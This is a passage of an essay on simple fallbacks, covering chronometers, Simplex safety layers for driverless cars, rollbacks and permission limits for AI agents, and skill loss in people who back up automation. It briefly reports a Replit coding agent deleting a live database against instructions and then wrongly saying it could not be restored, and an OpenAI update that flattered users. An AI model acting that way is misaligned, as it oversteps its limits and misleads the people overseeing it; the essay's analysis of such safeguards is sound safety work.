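Using one was much easier. An officer wound it at the same time each day and read the dial. Some winding keys had a clutch that slipped if the officer turned them the wrong way. A quartz chronometer needs even less attention. Officers can set it directly by radio, and according to Cult of Sea, it runs for at least a year on one set of batteries.

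Checking a chronometer against a trusted source of time was also easy, and an officer could do it without understanding the fusee or the balance wheel. These checks were essential because a chronometer's rate could change. Fitzgerald traces one English chronometer that gained 0.9 seconds a day when checked in 1866 and 3.2 when checked in 1867. A captain who relied on the 1866 rate for 60 days would have been off by 138 seconds, or 34.5 nautical miles at the equator.

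This suggests a more useful standard for AI, that a backup can be complicated inside if people can easily catch its mistakes. Black-Box Simplex, a design that checks each of the backup's plans before using it, follows the same principle. But the officer could check the chronometer against the correct time, and for many of the jobs people give to AI, nobody has the right answer when the check has to happen.

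### Four tests for a simple fallback

Whether a fallback can be cheap and simple depends on four things:

1. **A safe state.** Is there a condition in which people can leave the system without serious harm?
2. **A smaller job.** Can the backup do much less than the primary and still be useful?
3. **Simple inputs.** Can it work from a few direct measurements, such as speed or temperature?
4. **A simple monitor.** Is it easier to recognise that the primary is going wrong than to do the primary's job?

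| System | Safe state? | Smaller job? | Simple inputs? | Simple monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical process or power plant | Usually: shut down, if cooling continues | Yes: stop the process without having to run it well | Yes: temperature, pressure, flow | Yes: compare readings with fixed limits |
| Car | Usually: parked off the road | Yes: brake and pull over | Partly: speed is easy to measure, obstacles are not | Partly: the stopping distance is simple, detection is not |
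| Aircraft in flight | Only after landing | Partly: it can avoid the ground, but something must still land the aircraft | Mostly: height, speed, angle and a terrain map | Yes for the ground; harder for other aircraft |
| Medical triage model | No: patients still need care while it is off | Yes: pick out obvious emergencies | Yes for those emergencies, no for the rest | No: spotting a patient ranked too low takes medical judgement |
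| Language-model agent | Yes before it acts; afterwards only if someone can undo the action | Yes: block an action or restore a saved copy | Yes for the type of action, no for its content | Yes for permissions, no for the quality of the work |

The plant does best, but it can still be dangerous after it shuts down. A nuclear reactor that has just stopped still produces 6% or 7% of its full heat from radioactive decay. For a reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is about 200 megawatts. The reactors running at Fukushima in 2011 shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then cut off the power for cooling, and three of them melted down.

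A needless shutdown is also expensive. If a plant sells 1,000 megawatts of electricity at $50 a megawatt-hour, a day offline costs $1.2 million in lost sales. The shutdown circuit may be cheap compared with its false alarms, which are part of the cost of any backup in the break-even condition.

An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its fallback has to keep flying it. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of fixed-wing aircraft could fly in circles that do not cross, to give people time to intervene. They can circle only until the fuel runs low, so this is safe for perhaps an hour. A small drone has an easier option because it can fly to the nearest emergency landing site.

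Proving that even a small fallback works may take a lot of effort. When a machine's behaviour and its safety limits both follow linear equations, engineers can calculate a proven fallback and its monitor. Mehmood and colleagues point out that no direct method exists for other machines, including most aircraft and cars.

A triage model ranks patients by how urgently they need care. If the hospital switches it off, staff still have to rank patients. They could use a fixed score based on pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and a few other measurements, as many hospitals already do to spot patients who are getting worse. This backup and its inputs are simple, but it could miss someone with a dangerous condition whose readings are normal at first.

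The hospital could make the score more cautious, so that it marks more patients as urgent, but then those in danger could wait longer. Suppose 100 patients arrive, five of them are in danger, and the doctors can see four patients an hour. If the model marks eight patients as urgent, including all five, the doctors will see everyone in danger within two hours. If the cautious score marks 40 as urgent in no particular order, one of the five could wait ten hours.

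### A braking rule needs to know what is ahead

A car's stopping distance takes one line of arithmetic to calculate, but the monitor has to compare it with the distance to the nearest obstacle. In most driverless cars, a neural network helps find the obstacles, and a monitor that relies on that network is no more reliable than the network itself.

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) looked at four fatal crashes of cars under automated control for which investigators had published reports. In three, the system had not detected a large object in its path. In the fourth, it kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring them.

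Their solution is to give the backup a smaller job. It has to determine only how far away an object is and which part of the road it blocks, and it can ignore anything hidden behind the object. Underestimating the distance will slow the car needlessly, but overestimating it could cause a crash, so the design needs a strict limit only on how much the system can overestimate.

The fallback uses geometry to detect obstacles. A lidar sends out laser beams at slightly different downward angles, and on an open road the beams hit the ground at points that form a nearly flat line. Where the line suddenly tilts by more than a set angle, such as 10 degrees, the software treats the point as part of an obstacle. One processor core on a small onboard computer can analyse a full scan in about 40 milliseconds, so this part of the fallback needs little computing.

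Engineers can calculate exactly what the method can detect. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a lidar from Waymo's public research data, with 64 beams spread over 20 degrees and a range of 75 metres. If the beams are evenly spaced, at least two must hit any sufficiently wide upright obstacle 83 centimetres tall at 75 metres, which is enough to guarantee detection. An obstacle 30 centimetres tall, about the height of a person lying in the road, is certain to be detected only within 27 metres.

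That limits the car's speed. The next table assumes that the car brakes at 5 m/s² after a half-second delay. For bad weather, it uses Bansal and colleagues' rough rule that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth.

| Conditions | Distance at which detection is certain | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air, obstacle 83 cm tall | 75 m | 90 km/h |
| Clear air, obstacle 30 cm tall | 27 m | 51 km/h |
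| Haze, either obstacle | 7.5 m | 23 km/h |
| Dense fog | None | The guarantee does not apply |

The method needs lidar readings from a patch of road in front of the obstacle, but in dense fog the lidar's range was only 75 centimetres, and its nearest beam meets the road 6.7 metres away. The car also needs a way to detect fog, which Bansal and colleagues leave to other software. Very shiny, dark or transparent surfaces can also make the method fail. Zheng and colleagues recommend that perception software report "unknown" when conditions are outside its limits, so that later checks do not treat a doubtful reading as fact.

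A car with this backup brakes too often because the original design's only response to a missed obstacle is a full stop, and it treats an object in the next lane much like one straight ahead. *Synergistic Simplex*, from May 2026, tries to reduce unnecessary stops by letting the learned system and the safety layer exchange information.

The safety layer gets its lane markings from the learned system. If it finds an obstacle in the car's own lane that the learned system missed, it brakes. For an obstacle in a neighbouring lane it only releases the accelerator, and it ignores anything farther to the side. The safety layer can also send the obstacle's position to the learned planner and request a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes the safety check and otherwise brakes.

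The guarantee is that a car below the calculated speed will not hit a stationary obstacle if missing that obstacle is the only fault. If the lane detector fails as well, there is no guarantee, and the newer design is somewhat riskier than the old one. Suppose a lane fault alone leads to danger 10% of the time, a missed obstacle leads to danger 50% of the time unless the safety layer catches it, and a lane fault misleads the safety layer 20% of the time. When both faults are present, the chance of danger is:

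- with no safety layer: 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 55%
- with Perception Simplex: 10%
- with Synergistic Simplex: 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 19%

In simulation, the researchers made the learned system miss an obstacle in the car's lane or beside it, and ran each case ten times. They tested only the lane information here, because this learned system could not accept instructions to replan.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Trips completed, obstacle in the next lane | Average time of completed trips |
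|---|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

In a different simulator, with a planner that could accept instructions, the car got past an obstacle in its lane and finished the trip in 29 of 39 runs. Nobody has yet tested both links together in one car.

Ten runs without a collision would be consistent with a true collision rate as high as 26%, so the safety claim depends on the proof and its assumptions. These include working sensors and obstacles that stand still or move away, so the guarantee covers a lorry parked across a motorway but not a child who runs into the street. The main simulations also used clear daylight and empty roads.

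### What a language-model agent can fall back on

People who run an agent can stop it, withdraw one of its capabilities, return to an earlier model, switch to a smaller model or a fixed procedure, or hand the work to a person. Most of these options take little money or effort to set up, but using them takes more.

Stopping an agent works well before it has acted, but stopping it later can leave a task half finished. If someone stops an agent while it is moving customer records, some may be left in the old database and some in the new one. Programmers can prevent this by grouping the changes so that either all of them take effect or none do.

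In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it with Replit's rollback feature. The saved copy was a real fallback because, unlike Lemkin's instruction, it did not depend on what the agent did. After the incident, Replit separated its customers' test databases from their live ones.

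Withdrawing a capability is more selective. An agent with no internet connection cannot submit a form to a real website, and nobody has to understand the model to know that. However, the agent also cannot do any other work that needs the internet.

Cutting the connection is simple, but somebody first has to notice that the agent is doing harm. Holding every outgoing message for ten minutes would help only if somebody checked the messages in that time.

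A developer can also go back to an earlier model. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about 24 hours, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

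The earlier version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored was as complicated as the update it replaced. It made a good backup because it had been serving the same users a few days before, so OpenAI knew how it behaved. Restoring an earlier version fixes a fault that an update introduced, but not one that both versions share. It also becomes less useful with time, as customers build their software around the newer model.

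A rollback is possible only if someone has kept the old model ready to run. If its files take up a terabyte, storing them costs about $25 a month. Keeping one server with eight AI chips ready for it, at $2 per chip per hour, costs about $11,500 a month, and a popular service needs many servers. Customers usually can't keep a copy of a commercial model, so they depend on the developer to keep it available. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu, then brought it back for paying users within days because of complaints.

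A smaller model costs less to keep ready. At the GPT-5 launch, ChatGPT switched users to a smaller version once they reached their usage limit. This makes sense when computing power is short, but it helps less when the larger model gives bad answers, because the smaller model will probably make more mistakes and may share some of the larger one's.

For routine work, a fixed procedure can be a better fallback than another model. Suppose a company has to switch off an agent that handles 1,000 invoices a day. The staff can check 100 a day by hand, so after five working days 4,500 invoices are waiting. If a short program pays every invoice that exactly matches an order and a delivery record, provided the supplier's bank details have not changed, and 700 a day qualify, the backlog after five days is only 1,000. The program does a smaller job than the agent and uses simple inputs, and an accountant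 could check its rules in an afternoon.

A person has to handle the remaining invoices. Handing work to people is the most flexible fallback and usually the most expensive, since the company must pay enough of them to cope when the agent fails. Waymo's remote staff fell behind during the San Francisco power cut because there were too few of them. People also need time to find out what the agent has already done, and have to remember how to do the job.

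### Preventing only the worst outcome

A supporter of simple fallbacks could reply that a backup does not have to match the primary system, as long as it prevents the worst outcome. A position found with a chronometer was never accurate enough for entering a harbour, but it could keep a ship away from a reef in mid-ocean. The F-16's automatic pull-up has saved pilots' lives without being able to fly a mission.

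This is a good argument when people can name the worst outcome in advance and a simple measurement or rule can prevent it in time. Plant shutdown systems meet that condition, as does a car approaching a parked lorry in clear weather, and so do some dangers from AI agents. If a bank limits an agent's payment card to $500 a day, the agent cannot spend a million dollars overnight, however badly it reasons. An agent without permission to delete files cannot delete them. These limits are about as cheap and simple as a safeguard can be, and leaving them out just because they don't solve every problem would be careless.

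A company that runs 1,000 agents, each with a $500 daily limit, could lose $500,000 in a day if one flaw affected them all, so it also needs a limit on the total.

The argument fails when the fallback can itself cause the worst outcome. Pulling over was the wrong response for the Cruise car with a woman underneath it, and switching off a triage model could delay the patient who most needs a doctor. The argument also fails when an action is allowed by the rules but its content is harmful. An agent with permission to send emails can give a customer dangerously wrong advice, and one with permission to write software can add a security flaw that its owner's tests don't catch.

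Small mistakes can also add up without any single one crossing a limit. If a triage model ranks one patient in a hundred slightly too low, the hospital's monitor may not flag any individual case. Over 100,000 patients, 1,000 people would wait longer than they should. To find the pattern, the hospital has to compare the model's rankings with what later happened to the patients, which takes months and medical expertise.

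A very limited backup also gives its owner a reason to delay using it. OpenAI could replace its faulty update with a model that users already knew, so it gave up little by acting within days. A hospital or company whose only fallback is to turn the system off would lose the whole service by using it, so it may wait for stronger evidence of harm.

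## Can people keep the skill that a backup needs?

People can keep the skill if they practise it, but a reliable primary system leaves them few occasions to use it and gives their employers little reason to pay for practice. The equipment lasts longer than the skill. When the US Naval Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation in 2015, it still had its sextants, but it rebuilt the course with help from a school that had never stopped teaching the subject.

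### How the US Navy stopped and started again

The Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation in two steps, so some sources date the end to 1998 and others to 2006. The Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015) gives the earlier date. A review that began in 1996 found the required second-year course outdated, and the Academy's superintendent replaced it with more lessons on computer navigation. But Ocean Navigator's *Despite buzz. Navy will still teach stars* reported at the time that the Academy was dropping only the pencil-and-paper calculations. Midshipmen would still learn the sextant but would do the calculations with software.

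The Naval Academy removed celestial navigation in 2006, according to *Charting a New Course*, the Navy's announcement of the subject's return (Arneson, 2015). That year the Navy also stopped treating it as a core skill and ended training across the fleet. The Academy therefore ended the full course in 1998 and what was left of it in 2006.

| Year | Who was affected | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Naval Academy | Full course and hand calculation dropped, sextant kept |
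| 2000 | Officer training units at universities | Teaching stopped |
| 2006 | Naval Academy and fleet | Remaining teaching stopped |
| 2011 | Navigators of surface warships and their assistants | Training restored |
| 2015 | Naval Academy | Three hours of theory restored |
| 2026 | Future navigators of surface warships | Course now seven weeks, up from five in 2025 |

The Navy gave several reasons for the return. Ryan Rogers, a deputy head of department at the Academy, told the Los Angeles Times that the problem with relying on computers was that "there's no backup", and the newspaper attributed the change to the threat of cyberattack. Arneson thinks electrical faults, failing satellites and worn equipment are more likely to cause trouble than an attack. But those problems were just as possible in 2006, so a growing fear of attack probably explains the timing.

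Newspapers overstated the return of celestial navigation to the Naval Academy. The three hours of instruction consisted largely of slides, homework and tests, and a spokeswoman told Ocean Navigator that midshipmen "do not learn to use the sextant" in that time. Nearly 600 midshipmen a year got some practical experience on summer cruises. The Navy's school for surface warfare officers offered 26 hours of instruction, including sextant practice. In HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars*, a student guessed that learning to use the instrument properly could take a year.

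An instructor quoted in Michigan Public's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers* (2016) asked a class of 20 midshipmen who had ever found their position from the stars. One half-heartedly raised a hand and another wavered. The Naval Academy got teaching materials from the US Merchant Marine Academy at Kings Point, which had never stopped teaching celestial navigation. If Kings Point had also stopped, the Navy would have had to look for retired navigators, who were becoming scarce. A foundation that had kept the skill alive among some 500 enthusiasts closed in 2002 because, its founder said, the old navigators had died.

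### What merchant officers must know

The international convention on training seafarers, known as STCW, still requires deck officers to have the ability "to use celestial bodies to determine the ship's position" (quoted in Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Prudent Mariner's Insurance Policy*, 2025). But SOLAS does not require ships to carry a sextant, so officers may have to learn an instrument that their ship does not have.

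Norway tried to resolve this mismatch by ending the training. In a 2007 submission to the IMO, it argued that almost all ships navigated by satellite or land-based radio, and that dropping celestial navigation would make room for newer subjects such as integrated bridge systems. The IMO kept the requirement. Land-based radio navigation has since largely disappeared, partly because Norway shut down its own Loran-C transmitters.

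The IMO is now revising the whole training convention, and the proposal has been made again. IMO's *Template and additional information for the submission of proposals for phase 2* (2025) lists more than 400 items, one of which would delete celestial navigation, the sextant, and the use of the sun and stars to check the compass. Other items would modernise the training instead, for example by teaching the software that does the calculations. A non-governmental organisation had proposed the deletion in October 2024. According to a mariner in the forum thread *When the technology crutch is kicked*, the organisation called the skill obsolete and said that officers could not use it in practice because ships lacked sextants.

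That is a fair description of many ships, but a sextant costs very little compared with a ship, so not having one is a weak reason to drop the skill. A better argument is that training time is limited, and another contributor to the thread thinks officers would gain more from learning to match their instruments with what they see through the window. Losing track of position in mid-ocean is seldom an immediate danger, whereas a distracted officer in a busy channel can cause a collision within minutes.

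Supporters of the training see it as insurance against losing all electronics. An article published by the Company of Master Mariners of Australia makes this case, but also admits that the sextant on the average merchant ship is rarely used and that the skill fades without practice. An officer who passes an exam at 22 and first needs the skill at 45 can't count on still having it.

Deleting the compass checks would do more harm than deleting star sights. Out of sight of land, a crew can find the magnetic compass's error by comparing it with the known direction of the sun. They could compare it with the gyrocompass instead, but the gyrocompass may depend on satellite data. The change would therefore leave ships with the magnetic compass as a simple backup but fewer officers able to check it independently.

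DNV's *IMO Sub-Committee on Human Element, Training and Watchkeeping (HTW 12)* lists the questions under discussion in February 2026, including how much celestial navigation an officer still needs. Robinson (2026), in *Tales from the international training review*, expects no final decisions before 2029.

British reviewers have recommended keeping only part of the traditional training in celestial navigation. *Deck* (2023), a set of recommendations from the Cadet Training & Modernisation Working Group, kept sextant sights in the syllabus because officers still use them to verify their position on ocean voyages. It recommended dropping the technical maintenance of chronometers, which modern ones don't need, and teaching the calculations mainly with software, with manual calculation as the backup.

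Dropping the maintenance was sensible because the quartz clock had already made it unnecessary. The change to software is riskier. Cadets who normally use a program will get little practice at the manual method, which they will need only when the program is unavailable. The US Naval Academy made the same change in 1998 and dropped the whole subject eight years later, though the first decision may not have led to the second.

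### What serving officers remember

In *An Exploratory Study to Measure Sextant Technical Skills in an Increasingly Digitalized Marine Environment*, published in June 2026, Leclerc and Obeng tested 34 seafarers, from cadets to captains, aboard their ships. All had learned to use a sextant during their training. They had to match nine parts in a picture of a sextant to a list of names. Only one person got all nine right, and 21 got at least five. Ten handed back a blank sheet when asked which errors a user can adjust, and all 34 declined to adjust a real sextant.

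The refusals may indicate inability, but a busy officer may decline a test for other reasons. Naming the parts of a sextant is also a poor measure of skill. The British reviewers removed it from their syllabus because cadets can understand the instrument's errors without being able to name its parts.

Leclerc and Obeng found no significant link between the scores and how often people used a sextant, and suggest that this challenges the belief that practice preserves skill. The finding hardly challenges that belief, because the study had 34 people and could easily have missed a moderate effect. With a sample that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant. The study also didn't measure whether anyone could find a ship's position.

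### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why improving a machine can make its human backup worse. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, usually to eliminate human error. The operator is left to watch the machine and take over in situations the designers did not foresee. Those are often the hardest cases, and the operator now faces them without the daily practice of the old job.

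People get less practice with a backup as the main system becomes more reliable. If a ship's satellite navigation fails once a year, an officer who spends 20 years at sea will have about 20 chances to use the backup. If it fails once in 100 years, about four in five such officers will never have to use the backup.

Watching the machine doesn't replace doing the job. Bainbridge cites research showing that even a motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Operators also learn by acting and seeing the result, which someone who only watches seldom gets to do. If the machine decides faster than a person can, or uses more information, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them.

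Bainbridge also warned that the first years of automation can be misleading. The first people to supervise an automated plant once ran it by hand, so they can still step in, but their successors never learned how. Suppose a hospital starts using a model to rank patients for triage, and a fifth of its nurses leave each year. After five years, only about a third of the nurses will have done the job there without the model.

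She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training people. That investment is hard to justify to a manager who bought the automation to save on staff.

### Skill loss after AI

The best-known evidence from medicine concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

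| Period | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Chance alone would be unlikely to produce a fall of six percentage points, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The doctors were experienced, so this would be a loss of established skill.

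But the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never received AI, so something besides the doctors' skill may have changed. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The last row is also puzzling, because doctors found fewer adenomas with AI than they had found without it a few months before. Either they lost skill so fast that the loss outweighed the AI's help, or the patients or the workload had changed too. A better test would be to randomly assign some doctors to use AI for several months and others to work without it, and then measure how well both groups perform without AI.

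There is randomised evidence for people who are still learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than those without one, but scored 17% lower in the exam that followed, when they no longer had the chatbot. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. This supports Bainbridge's worry about the second generation more than it supports fears about experts.

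Airline pilots retain some parts of their flying skill better than others. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. If that holds elsewhere, a short practice session that covers only the manual part of a skill will miss the part that fades most.

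### When the fallback for an AI system is a person

A person who takes over from an AI system needs enough time, recent practice and enough colleagues. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control at 70 miles an hour when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The slowest would have travelled about 800 metres before taking control, and by then a car that follows UN Regulation No. 157 could have begun to stop itself. After taking the wheel, a driver must still work out what is wrong.

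Practicing without the reliable system has a downside even when it takes no extra working time. Suppose AI raises the share of colonoscopies in which doctors find an adenoma by five percentage points, and a clinic does 200 of its 2,000 yearly examinations without it to keep its doctors in practice. In about ten of those patients, the doctors will miss adenomas they would have found with AI. The clinic should count these misses among the downsides of keeping its backup.

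A hospital can make unaided practice safer by having the doctor work first and the AI check afterwards. A radiologist, for example, can record an opinion on a scan before seeing the AI's, at no risk to the patient. This is harder in colonoscopy because the camera soon moves past a growth, but the AI could hold back its alerts until the doctor is about to leave each section of bowel. Practising on a simulator poses no risk to patients, but it can only cover failures that somebody has thought of.

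Practice keeps people skilled, but it doesn't ensure that there are enough of them. Suppose an AI system decides 2,000 insurance claims a day, and ten clerks stay competent by each deciding a few by hand. If each clerk can manage 40 a day when the system fails, together they can decide only 400. The company would need 40 more clerks or a rule for choosing which 400 claims matter most, and it should decide between these options before the system fails.

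### Testing a fallback that does not forget

An automatic fallback keeps its instructions perfectly, but its battery can die, a sensor can drift, or an update to the rest of the machine can leave it with the wrong braking distance. Nobody notices, because the fallback isn't in use. If a hidden fault occurs at a random moment between two tests, it lasts for half the interval on average. For a backup that is tested fairly often:

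share of time broken ≈ time between tests ÷ (2 × average time to a fault)

Suppose a backup develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average, and engineers repair each fault as soon as a test reveals it. The table uses the exact calculation because the short formula overstates the share of time the backup is faulty when tests are rare.

| Time between tests | Share of time the backup is broken |
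|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.4% |
| 1 year | 5% |
| 5 years | 21% |
| 10 years | 37% |

If engineers designed this backup to fail once in 1,000 demands and tested it yearly, it would therefore fail about once in 20. With monthly tests, it would fail about once in 200, still about five times the design rate.

A good test covers every step from detecting a failure to running on the backup. American hospitals have to run their emergency generators under load for at least 30 minutes every month, because an engine that starts may still fail when it has to supply real equipment. For a Simplex system, engineers could deliberately have the learned controller issue a dangerous command while the machine has plenty of room to recover, and see whether the monitor switches to the backup in time. Netflix has gone further with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down working servers in its video service at random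 during office hours, when engineers are there to deal with the consequences.

Navies can test people in the same way. In 2016 Harts, who commanded the destroyer USS *Benfold*, challenged four Kings Point cadets and the ship's own quartermasters to navigate from Japan to Guam without GPS or inertial navigation. They used sextants, books, a watch and a pocket calculator. Over 1,341 miles the ship was never more than four miles off its track, close enough to sight the island. Harts admitted to being too rusty to teach celestial navigation, so the drill depended on cadets whose school had continued to teach it.

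On the first night, the crew checked their star fix against GPS and found it was within five miles. Keeping the primary system running in the background makes such a drill safer and lets people check how well they did. A drill also restores the skill it tests, unlike a test of a dead battery, which only shows that it needs replacing.

The U.S. Navy's surface forces commander now requires every ship on an open-ocean passage to practise celestial navigation, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet*. An instructor quoted there says that officers who learn the manual methods first are better at noticing when the electronic display looks wrong. The Navy has an interest in reporting successes, so it would be less likely to publish an account of a ship that got lost. Merchant ships could easily copy the rule. An article from the U.S. Naval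 Institute argues that taking sights adds little work when traffic is light.

Tests can cause accidents. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of whether its slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. The operators had disabled several safety systems and let the reactor become unstable before they began. A test of a backup needs its own safe state to return to, and somebody with authority to stop it.
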